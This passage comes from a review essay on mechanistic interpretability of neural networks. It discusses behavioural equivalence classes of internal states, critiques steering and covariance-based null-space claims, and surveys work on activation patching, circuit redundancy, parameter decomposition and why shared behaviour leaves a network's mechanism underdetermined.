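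Across ten random choices of v⊥, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.080 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama. By convention, a difference below 0.2 is negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that large families of vectors are behaviourally equivalent, but this inference has several problems.

One limitation is the small size of the perturbation. The researchers drew v⊥ with length 1, did not rescale v, and aimed to keep the length of v + v⊥ close to that of v. By Pythagoras' theorem, this is possible only if v⊥ is much shorter than v. If v has length 10, for example, v + v⊥ has a length of about 10.05. Such a small addition could leave the scores unchanged even if it were far from the null space, especially as small perturbations in random directions affect language models less than perturbations along their features.

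A more serious problem is that steering may not have moved the scores at all. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added v⊥ alone, the scores were between 95.9 and 100.6 per cent of those with v. They count this in favour of equivalence, but their theory predicts that if v⊥ is in the null space, adding it alone should have no effect, and the text should score the same as unsteered text. We would expect equal scores under v, v⊥ and v + v⊥ if the measure barely responds to steering. The relevant quantity is therefore the change from the unsteered score.

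The researchers also expected a high correlation across prompts between the scores under v and under v + v⊥, but the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.41. In a further experiment on four types of prompt, all 24 differences were above the 0.2 threshold, and seven were above 0.5. Even for the prompts most like those used to extract the vectors, the differences were between 0.22 and 0.44.

They also compared logits, this time with a v⊥ as long as v. They divided the distance between the logits under v and v + v⊥ by the distance between the logits under v and a random vector of the same length. The ratio was between 0.49 and 0.90, and they take values below 1 as evidence of equivalence. But a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v in a high-dimensional space, so replacing v with one is a step about √2 times the length of v, while adding v⊥ is a step of only the length of v. The ratio would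 therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71, even if the logits responded equally to every direction and there were no null space. The six reported ratios average 0.70. In Qwen, the longer v⊥ also shifted the logits about as much as steering did, which a vector in the null space could not do.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space takes up 86 to 94 per cent of activation space, based on the covariance of activations for 200 prompts. Covariance measures how natural states vary, not how the output responds to changes in them, and the two can differ completely. In the small network with states (x, 0, x), h₂ never varies, so an estimate based on covariance would place it in the null space, although the output is more sensitive to h₂ than to any other unit. In the same network, h₁ varies with every input but has no effect on the output.

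A covariance matrix from 200 prompts also has a rank of at most 199. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, it would show no variation in at least 3,897 directions, regardless of how later layers used them. The percentages also do not match the paper's formula, which gives 98.6 per cent for Llama, with its reported rank of 57, and 93.2 per cent for Qwen, with its reported rank of 139. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not measure the null space directly.

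Their argument still shows that we cannot infer from a steering vector's success that it is the only vector that would work, or the one the network uses. The experiments do not establish how many equivalent vectors there are. Researchers could investigate this by choosing a v⊥ of the same length as v, measuring changes relative to unsteered text, and calculating directly how the logits respond to v⊥.

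### Designs that support claims about natural states

Some interventions produce only natural states. If two prompts differ only in their last token, copying the whole last-position state at some layer from the first prompt's run into the second's reproduces the first run exactly from that layer on. The result applies to natural states, but it adds nothing to running the first prompt. It shows that two natural states share a class, but not which part of either state matters.

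To find out which part of a state matters, an experimenter has to change one part and hold the rest fixed, which usually creates a state that no input produces. The result can still support a claim about natural states if later layers process the patched state in the same way. The clearest evidence of this would be the patched state becoming identical to a natural member of the class at a later layer, as patched B2 did. In a language model, researchers would have to settle for close agreement, tested in many contexts.

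Researchers can also check whether the patch activates units that are silent on natural members of the class, and disable any it does activate. Grant and colleagues suggest a similar check of which ReLUs are on. Most language models use smooth activation functions, so researchers would first have to decide how small a value must be to count as silent.

Choosing the direction from what a known component does, rather than from the output, also gives better evidence of a natural route. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most shifts attention between the two names in the heads that copy a name to the output. Patching along that direction flipped 45.1 per cent of the answers, compared with 74.8 per cent for the direction they had optimised on the output. The direction with the smaller effect is still the better evidence, because it was derived from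 heads already known to carry out the task.

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps patched states close to natural ones. When training an alignment between a network and an algorithm, they add a loss that penalises the distance between each patched state and a target. The target is the average of natural states for which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patch is meant to produce. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small weight on this loss brought the patched states closer to the natural distribution without reducing the accuracy of the interventions.

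In artificial data with ten classes, a version of the loss that covers only the causally relevant dimensions reduced the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. Alignments trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, distance from the natural distribution accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on such classes. But these runs used three training methods, so other differences between the methods may explain part of that relationship.

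Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. The loss penalises both harmless and harmful departures, and its target can be poor. In their ReLU network, for example, if A1 and A2 count as having the same value, the target is their average, which is not in class A. Using the nearest natural state with the right values as the target would avoid this problem.

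## Whether the class adds anything to the computation that produced it

Even if an experimenter tests only natural states and finds no sign of a hidden pathway, a sceptic can object that the class itself does nothing, because the computations that produced its members account for everything it seems to explain. This is the summary view, the deflationary answer to whether behavioural equivalence classes are real.

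### The case for a mere summary

The view starts from the fact that states in the same class can arise in very different ways. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" because of what it has learned about a building, and it completes "The capital of Italy is" with the same word because of what it has learned about a country.

On this view, the weights and components carry out the whole computation. An attention head multiplies the particular vector it receives by its weight matrices, and no component receives a class as input. The definition of a class guarantees only that its members lead to the same output. Anyone who knows the weights and a member's history can work out its class, so the class seems to add nothing to what they know.

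This last step can be made exact. Let X be the input, M the class of the internal state that X produces, and E any later effect in the network. Then

I(E; M | X) = 0,

where the left side is the information, in bits, that M gives about E to someone who already knows X. It is zero because the input fixes both M and E. The history always screens off the class.

But the argument proves too much. The same equation holds if M is a single neuron, the whole internal state, or the variable B₁ in the matching task, since the input fixes all of these. If that made a variable a mere summary, nothing between the input and the output would belong to the mechanism, including the activity of the circuits that supposedly do the work. The summary view therefore needs a different claim, that the history still matters to someone who knows the class:

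I(E; X | M) > 0.

The history adds nothing once the whole internal state h is known, because at the last position of a fixed prompt the upstream computation can affect the output only through h. Two inputs that produced the same h would therefore have identical effects from then on. (For outputs at later positions, h must also include the earlier layers' states, which attention can still reach.) The dispute is about whether later components respond to anything in h besides what determines its class M.

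A network's weights only ever act on a particular internal state, but that does not settle whether the class adds anything to the computation. A kitchen scale only ever receives a particular object, yet its reading depends only on how heavy the object is. The network's weights are also the same for every input, so they cannot by themselves explain why one prompt leads to "Rome" and another to "Paris". Explaining this requires identifying a difference between the two internal states, which could be a difference in class or something finer.

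### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers have a related worry about methods that analyse one layer's activations in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe that layer's vectors in few bits, from features of the model, which are the parts that the network's computation uses. A good set of model features makes the causal graph of the whole network simple, and it can differ in several ways from a good set of activation features.

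Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs 2x + y. In all its data, (x, y) happens to lie on a winding curve, but the weights do not depend on this. Someone who plots the activations will see the curve and may conclude that the network has learned it. A clustering method would cut the curve into segments, while the downstream map groups states by their value of 2x + y, so the states in each class lie on a straight line. One such line may cross the curve at several distant points, which then share a class.

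In another example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few active directions, so it will learn four labels such as "red square", which let it describe each object with one direction instead of two. These labels describe the activations well but do not separate colour from shape, as the later layers do.

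The third example is a layer of ten neurons that jointly approximate the square of a number x:

x² ≈ w₁ReLU(a₁x + b₁) + … + w₁₀ReLU(a₁₀x + b₁₀).

Later layers receive only this weighted sum, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, w, affects them. The states also vary in other directions as x changes, but only as a by-product of the approximation. A method that looks for the directions of greatest variation may therefore miss w. The problem would be harder to notice in a large layer that computed thousands of such functions with overlapping groups of neurons, because many of the by-products would look meaningful.

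Behavioural equivalence classes describe this example better than clusters do. If the approximation is good, the states for x = 3 and x = −3 both lead to 9 and so share a class, although different neurons may be active. A clustering method would instead group the state for 3 with the state for 2.9. The gradient of the output with respect to the ten neurons is w, so information about how the neurons are used downstream identifies the direction that the activations alone do not reveal.

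The criticism also partly applies to classes defined by downstream use. If the behaviour is a full description of the object, the four kinds of object form four classes, which match the labels the autoencoder found. To recover colour and shape, a researcher has to examine the components that read each one and partition the states separately for each.

Defenders of activation methods reply that these examples show only that an analysis can go wrong. A layer's activations contain everything the later layers need for the prediction, so they are a sensible place to start. Researchers can then remove or strengthen a proposed feature to see whether the model uses it. Critics answer that changing a direction merely close to the right one would also have an effect.

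The defenders also argue that a different level of detail need not mislead. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red in the example, so someone who traces the effects of both can recover the role of colour. The critics respond that the same defence would justify studying individual neurons, which lose no information. The hard part is working out how to recombine the pieces, which requires information about later layers. Activation methods are still a useful source of candidates, but this exchange gives no reason to treat a cluster as part of the mechanism before testing its downstream role.

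### Regions fitted without the output

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, provide a test case. They divided the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into regions with a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that never consults the network's output. It describes a state in region k as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which states in that region vary, and z says how far the state lies along each. They fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations each, and assigned each state to the regions most likely to have produced it.

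Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered broad themes such as film genres. These regions are not classes of states with the same next token. In the "National" region, adding one local direction promoted words such as "League" and "Football", while adding another promoted "Commission" and "Congress". A theme could also extend over several regions. Of 670 regions, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

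Shafran and colleagues ran a benchmark of interchange interventions to test whether the model used the regions. Some tasks concern a property of a place, such as its continent, and another concerns a pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They trained a mask to select which centres and local directions to swap between inputs. The table gives accuracy for Gemma-2-2B, in per cent, with distributed alignment search as a supervised comparison.

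| Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Regions, centres and local directions | Regions, centres only | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

For the three properties of places, swapping centres alone worked as well as swapping centres and local directions, but for the answer position, accuracy fell by half without the local directions. A state's region therefore contains most of the information this method can find about a continent, but much of the information about the answer's position lies in differences between states within a region.

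The regions succeeded even though the method that drew them had no information about behaviour. But the mask learned from labelled examples which pieces to swap, so the regions alone did not identify the variables. The sparse autoencoder was also given a mask learned this way and did worse on every task in both models, which suggests that the regions provided better candidates.

Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving a state part of the way towards a centre:

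h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ.

On Gemma, this method's median score for producing fluent text about the intended concept was roughly double that of sparse autoencoder features. On Llama, the median was about a third higher at one of the two layers, but not at the other. Prompting and a supervised steering method scored higher still. The result shows that the centre of a region has a recognisable effect, but not that the states around it are interchangeable, because the formula also removes part of the original state as α grows. A more direct test would swap two natural states from the same region and measure what changes in later layers.

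### Different circuits for the same computation

The summary view also requires members of a class to have different histories, which is harder to establish than it seems. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control.

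The circuits were extracted with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Three extractions for each model and condition gave 75 circuits. Low-frequency circuits were larger than high-frequency ones in all but the smallest model, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37 per cent of the connections found in at least one of them. Judged by structure alone, the model might seem to copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

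Bayat Makou and colleagues call this appearance phantom specialization because the circuits were largely interchangeable. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71 per cent of a full circuit's accuracy, but those present in at least three recovered at least 99 per cent in the four larger models.

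Much of the variation came from the extraction. Only about 1 per cent of the connections specific to one band appeared in all three extractions for that band. When a network has several workable connections, a small difference in the data can change which ones the algorithm keeps. The researchers describe the results as samples from an equivalence class of circuits. This class contains subgraphs rather than internal states, but it matters for the summary view, since two states may seem to have different histories only because an algorithm selected different parts of the same computation.

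A control experiment showed that the method can detect histories that really differ. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give an answer memorised in training. In six models, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not recall, and disabling the MLPs in those layers had the reverse effect. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21 per cent, whereas circuits extracted repeatedly under the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent. The connections specific to one rule did not help under the other.

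For the copying task, they also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, replacing the state at the final position made the model produce the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The swap never transferred the target in the first three layers.

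These figures are for the layer where the swap worked best, which in two of the four models was the last one. Replacing the whole state at the last layer transfers the answer however the model computed it, so even states from the copying rule and the memory rule might pass this test. The result is more informative for the two largest models, where a little processing remained after the best layer. There, it suggests that the remaining layers handle the answer the same way whether the word is rare or common.

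One real difference between the bands was that the prediction decoded at each layer settled later for rare words than for common ones. In the largest model, the gap was about 29 per cent of the network's depth, or seven of its 24 layers. At a layer between those two points, two states may both lead to a correct copy, although one already carries the answer and the other still depends on later layers to produce it. Knowing only that both belong to the class of successful copies, we could not tell which later components each still needs.

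These results suggest that upstream differences stop mattering at some depth, which may vary between inputs. A researcher could use the control task to look for that depth by choosing prompts for which copying and memory give the same answer, swapping states between the two rules, and checking at which layer the later components stop responding to the difference. Unlike a comparison of circuits, this test would use states from one class that are known to have different histories.

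### Dividing up the weights instead

If weights do the work, they may be a better place to look for mechanistic units than activation space. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W of a small language model into simple pieces, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + ….

Piece c multiplies the vector Uc by the number Vc · h, where h is the state it is applied to, and adds the product to the result. A second network learns to predict which pieces are necessary at each position of a text. The training favours decompositions in which few pieces are necessary at a time and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output, even when an adversarial search chooses the combination to change it as much as possible.

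The requirement about combinations rules out a decomposition that invents a separate set of weights for every training input, each producing the right output for that input alone. Such a decomposition would match the model's behaviour without explaining how the model works, much as a class label can restate an output without explaining it. It fails the requirement because switching on sets invented for other inputs would spoil the result.

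The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were necessary at each position. Allowing up to eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number used. By contrast, transcoders, which imitate a layer's input and output with learned features, used more features as their capacity grew. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect divisions in the network and not just the number of pieces the researchers made available. The pieces also crossed architectural boundaries, with a single pair accounting for much of the attention to the previous word across several attention heads.

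Bushnaq and colleagues then studied how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", which it does with a probability of 0.586. With only six pieces switched on, the probability rose to 0.895. Four of them carried information from "princess" to the next position, and two responded to "lost" and favoured a pronoun. But when an adversary could switch on any of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of attack. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they leave out the computation that suppresses other answers.

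For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his", and 95 of the 150 pieces appeared again at the same positions. Two states can therefore lead to different words while relying on many of the same pieces. Grouping states by the pieces they need would give different groups from grouping them by output.

The decomposition is still approximate. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. A long enough adversarial search could also find supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal ruined the output. In one test, the researchers made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face by rewriting a single piece, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

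Classes of states are not redundant even when the weights are divided into pieces. Each piece depends on h only through the number Vc · h, so two states that give the same number are equivalent for that piece. Each piece therefore partitions activation space in its own way, regardless of the final output. The researchers cannot tell from the weights alone that a direction concerns women or brackets, so they also have to look at the inputs on which a piece is active to say what it does.

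The decomposition offers another way to run the membership test. A researcher could check whether the members of a behavioural class give similar values to all the pieces that affect later computation, or whether some members rely on one set of pieces and the rest on another. The decomposition could also show where a common set replaces those two.

### When membership makes the history irrelevant

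In the toy network with outputs y and z, if the four pictures are equally common, someone who knows nothing about the picture has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about z. Knowing whether y fired reduces this only to 0.69 bits, while knowing the picture removes it completely. The class therefore leaves out about 85 per cent of the information about z, which the history supplies, so the summary view is right about this class.

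In the network that fires for exactly one bar and passes only y to later components, the figure is zero from y onwards. The summary view is therefore wrong about the class from that point on, but it is right about the earlier layer, where the two kinds of member take separate routes.

A narrow set of inputs can make a class appear to screen off the history when it does not. If the sample contained only blank pictures and pictures with a vertical bar, y would determine z. Researchers therefore need to sample several different histories for each class.

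Traces of the prompt remain in a language model's internal state, so before the output, the class screens off the history only approximately at best. Researchers can measure how much the history still adds to a prediction of some later quantity once the class is known. It may add almost nothing for one effect and a lot for another. For example, knowing the region was enough to predict the continent but not the position of an answer.

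The clearest case of screening off in a language model occurs outside the network. A program that receives only the word "Rome" cannot respond to whether the model reached that word through the Colosseum or the capital of Italy, but the model can, because attention still has access to the states from which it computed the word.

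## Why shared behaviour leaves the mechanism open

A researcher who sees only a model's output, such as the word "Rome", cannot tell how the model produced it. If two whole networks can behave identically but have different internal organisation, grouping them by behaviour cannot by itself show how either one is organised.

For example, there are at least two ways to build the picture network that fires for exactly one bar. Design 1 is the earlier version, with one unit for a vertical bar alone and another for a horizontal bar alone. Design 2 has one unit that is on when there is at least one bar and another that is on unless there are two bars. Its output fires only if both units are on.

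| Picture | Design 1: vertical alone, horizontal alone | Design 2: at least one, not both | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Vertical bar | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Horizontal bar | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Both bars | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

Both designs sort the four pictures into the same two classes. In design 1, the two pictures with one bar produce different intermediate states, and disabling one unit stops the output for only one of them. In design 2, both pictures produce the same intermediate state, and disabling either unit stops the output for both. At this layer, the one-bar class fails the membership test in design 1 and passes it in design 2, even though the two networks' outputs match for every picture.

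### What behaviour does fix

Behaviour also leaves open whether equivalent states lie close together. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the ways a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x can solve a given task. They found that the hidden states can take almost any arrangement, and demonstrated this with a network whose hidden states form the shape of an elephant.

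Suppose a network takes the input (x₁, x₂) and must output x₁. Its hidden layer can hold (x₁, cx₂), with an output weight of zero on the second number, so every value of c gives the same function. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) both produce the output 1, but their hidden states are identical if c is 0 and 500 units apart if c is 100.

Other pressures can remove this freedom. In the solution that minimises the sum of the squared weights, the hidden state keeps only the part of the input that affects the output. Two inputs with the same output therefore have the same hidden state, and each class contains one natural state. Braun and colleagues also show that a network must use a task-specific arrangement if its output is to withstand random changes to its weights. In the small case, an error e in the second output weight adds ecx₂ to the output, so a large c makes the output sensitive to that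 error. Good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs do not impose the same restriction. The proofs cover only linear networks, although simulations of non-linear ones agreed with them. These results suggest that if equivalent states lie together in a trained network, the cause is something about how it was optimised, since the function alone does not require it.

Behaviour constrains a language model's last layer more tightly than its earlier layers. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem about two models that give exactly the same next-token probabilities for every input. Their final vectors must be related by an invertible linear map, provided that the final vectors and the unembedding vectors span all the available dimensions. The paper also proves that this does not hold for models whose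 probabilities are only nearly equal. However small the average difference allowed, some pairs of models within that limit have final vectors that are far from any linear relation. The theorem also places no restriction on earlier layers, where most of the computation happens.

### A loop and a chain

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two noisy networks with identical outputs but very different organisation. One is a recurrent network of four units, each with the value +1 or −1. At every step, each unit takes the product of the other three, with occasional random errors. The experimenter sets the value of unit 1 as the input and reads the same unit two steps later as the output.

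After one step, the other three units' new values each include unit 1's starting value as a factor. When unit 1 multiplies them together at the second step, its own starting value appears three times and every other starting value appears twice. Since (−1)² = 1, the others cancel, and the output is the input plus noise.

The second network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with random errors. He and colleagues chose the error rate so that the third unit, read two steps after the input, matches the recurrent network exactly. In both networks, the output equals the input with a probability of about 57.8 per cent, whatever the starting values of the other units.

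They measured the difference in organisation with integrated information, φ, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. φ measures how much of its power to constrain its own past and next states a system would lose if it were cut in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits. The chain has a φ of zero because its first unit doesn't depend on the other units, so cutting the connections into that unit destroys nothing. The example works whether or not φ has anything to do with consciousness, because it needs only a property of the mechanism that differs between the networks.

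### The price of a claim about mechanism

He's group also worked out which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish. For a claim about a mechanism θ, they consider every mechanism θ′ for which the claim would be false, and ask how well the average trial distinguishes θ from the θ′ that is hardest to rule out:

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ].

Here a is a type of trial, wₐ is the share of trials of that type, and Pₐ is the distribution of its results. KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because the worst case may only be approached.)

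Suppose a procedure may assert a false claim with a probability of at most α. If D* is zero, the procedure will assert the true claim with a probability of at most α too, however many trials it runs. If D* is above zero, any procedure that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs an average of at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, for example, that is about 300.

For the loop and the chain, D* is zero if the experimenter only sets the input and reads the output two steps later, so no amount of such data can show that the recurrent network has a φ above zero. But recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

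These two networks also give different outputs after one step or three, so a broader definition of behaviour would have distinguished them. However, He and colleagues prove that for any delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same behaviour at that delay and a φ of zero.

Recording only some of a network's internal units can also leave its mechanism open. When the experimenter cannot record one of the four units, mechanisms whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings of a single step. When several units are hidden in a network of this type, even long recordings reveal only the product of their reliabilities. The experimenter can get the missing information by directly setting one of the hidden units.

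### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

The same researchers then used interchange interventions on sets of components in trained networks. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set for which the output follows the source input at a rate above some threshold.

Thirty small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, learned to report with 100 per cent accuracy whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the circuit size was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

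They also studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. The task was to complete a sentence with the recipient's name, and all six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads at the 90 per cent threshold, and the others needed two.

Some of these counts depend on the exact threshold. The best three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, and the best pairs in two of the other models succeeded 90.5 and 90.7 per cent of the time. A threshold of 91 per cent would raise all three counts by one. But the contrast between GPT-2 small and the others does not depend on so small a margin, because its best pair succeeded only 46.6 per cent of the time.

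Claims close to the threshold also take more interventions to establish, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold. The claim that three heads suffice in GPT-2 small took a median of 93,916 interventions, while the claim that two suffice took 391 in a model whose best pair succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time.

He and colleagues audited seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit they wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads suffice" and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, and 89 per cent of these counts fell within the predicted range. Proving that a set of heads was the smallest possible was harder, because it meant ruling out every smaller set. Three models in one family recalled capital cities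 with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger one each needed exactly three.

The audits show how many heads can carry an answer, but not what the heads do with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of a component's role, and that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change. The phantom specialization that Bayat Makou and colleagues found is another reason not to infer different algorithms from different circuits. So the circuit sizes show that equally accurate networks can distribute a computation differently, but not that they use different algorithms.

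### Many explanations of one small network

The same problem arises within a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, as in the one-bar picture network. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

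In their first search, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Their second search started from algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. The search covered only two algorithms, which correspond to the two designs of the picture network. Both fitted the same trained network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto its neurons.

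As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

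These counts may include near-duplicates, because a circuit did not have to be minimal and adding a harmless connection to one valid circuit could produce another. Each of the 85 circuits supports the claim that its part of the network could compute XOR alone, and these claims can all be true. The circuits conflict as explanations only if each is supposed to be the way the complete network computes XOR.

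*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested for similar redundancy in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. It used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those they had when the model was given only the first step, naming the country. For 28 of 32 questions, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France") above the final one ("Paris").

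With 12 neurons there are only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference on its own. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results. The experiment compared the scores of the two answers and did not check what the model would write for each pair of subsets. Overwriting the neurons with values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

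### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many circuits can carry out one algorithm and many algorithms can fit one circuit, comparing networks by a single explanation of each may be misleading. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, proposes comparing sets of implementations instead. Two interpretations count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

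Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They take a model and make a variant of it by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then ask whether the model's internal states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set of states into the other. If q is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score, which they call congruity, is

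1 − |2q − 1|.

The score is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer half the time, in which case the other model looks like just another variant.

The congruity score was calibrated on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Six hand-written algorithms solved the task, four by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates, and each had 100 implementations. Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. All the models were at least 96 per cent accurate, so the score detected a difference that accuracy did not reveal.

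When language models completed a sentence with the recipient's name, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. But models in the same family also share training data and design choices, which could make their internal states similar for other reasons. Two Pythia models also had unexpectedly high scores with GPT-2 models.

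Congruity directly measures the similarity of internal states, so it supports a conclusion about algorithms only if networks with similar internal states also implement similar algorithms. Sun and Toneva prove bounds on this connection, but the bounds weaken as the interpretation becomes more general. In the extreme case, the interpretation is just the input-output function, which every network with the same behaviour implements, whatever its internal workings.

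Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, criticise common similarity scores such as RSA and CKA. These scores compare how two networks arrange a set of inputs in activation space, but do not show how individual neurons divide the work. Bertram's group trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with an extra loss that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent, and three standard similarity scores did not change significantly.

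The measure of the neurons' organisation represents each neuron as a point positioned by its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the resulting clouds. On this measure, similarity to the ordinary networks fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also used more separate pathways for different digits and were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent for the ordinary networks). The networks therefore shared their behaviour only on ordinary test images.

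The result from Bertram and colleagues means that two networks can arrange behaviourally equivalent states in much the same way and still process them through differently organised neurons. They do not claim that their measure identifies causal circuits or that the standard scores are useless.

### Underdetermined mechanisms and missing facts

These results support the conclusion that someone without access to a network's internals cannot determine its mechanism from behaviour alone. They do not support the much stronger conclusion that there is no fact about which mechanism the network has. That would require incompatible accounts of a network that agree about the result of every possible internal recording and intervention, and none of these experiments provides them.

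One internal recording distinguishes the loop from the chain, and disabling one unit distinguishes the two picture networks. The XOR explanations all meet the criteria that Méloux and colleagues applied, but those criteria cover only some of the experiments possible on a network with six hidden units. An experimenter could disable each unit in turn and record which inputs get the wrong answer, and the results would be the same whichever of the 45,543 interpretations the experimenter preferred. Similarly, the theorem that sufficiently flexible maps can fit any algorithm to any network shows that the test is too permissive, not that the network lacks a particular organisation.

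In consciousness research, the "unfolding argument" against theories that tie consciousness to causal structure relies on feed-forward networks that behave the same as recurrent ones. Critics respond that these networks show only that implementations can't be distinguished by behaviour. Researchers can still tell the implementations apart by recording or intervening inside the systems.

Neuroscientists have distinguished between rival mechanisms by silencing parts of the brain. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Activity in both halves of a motor region predicted the movement, which could mean that each half worked alone, that they were backups for each other, or that each needed the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the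 wait ended. This suggested that the halves were partly redundant and that either could restore the other.

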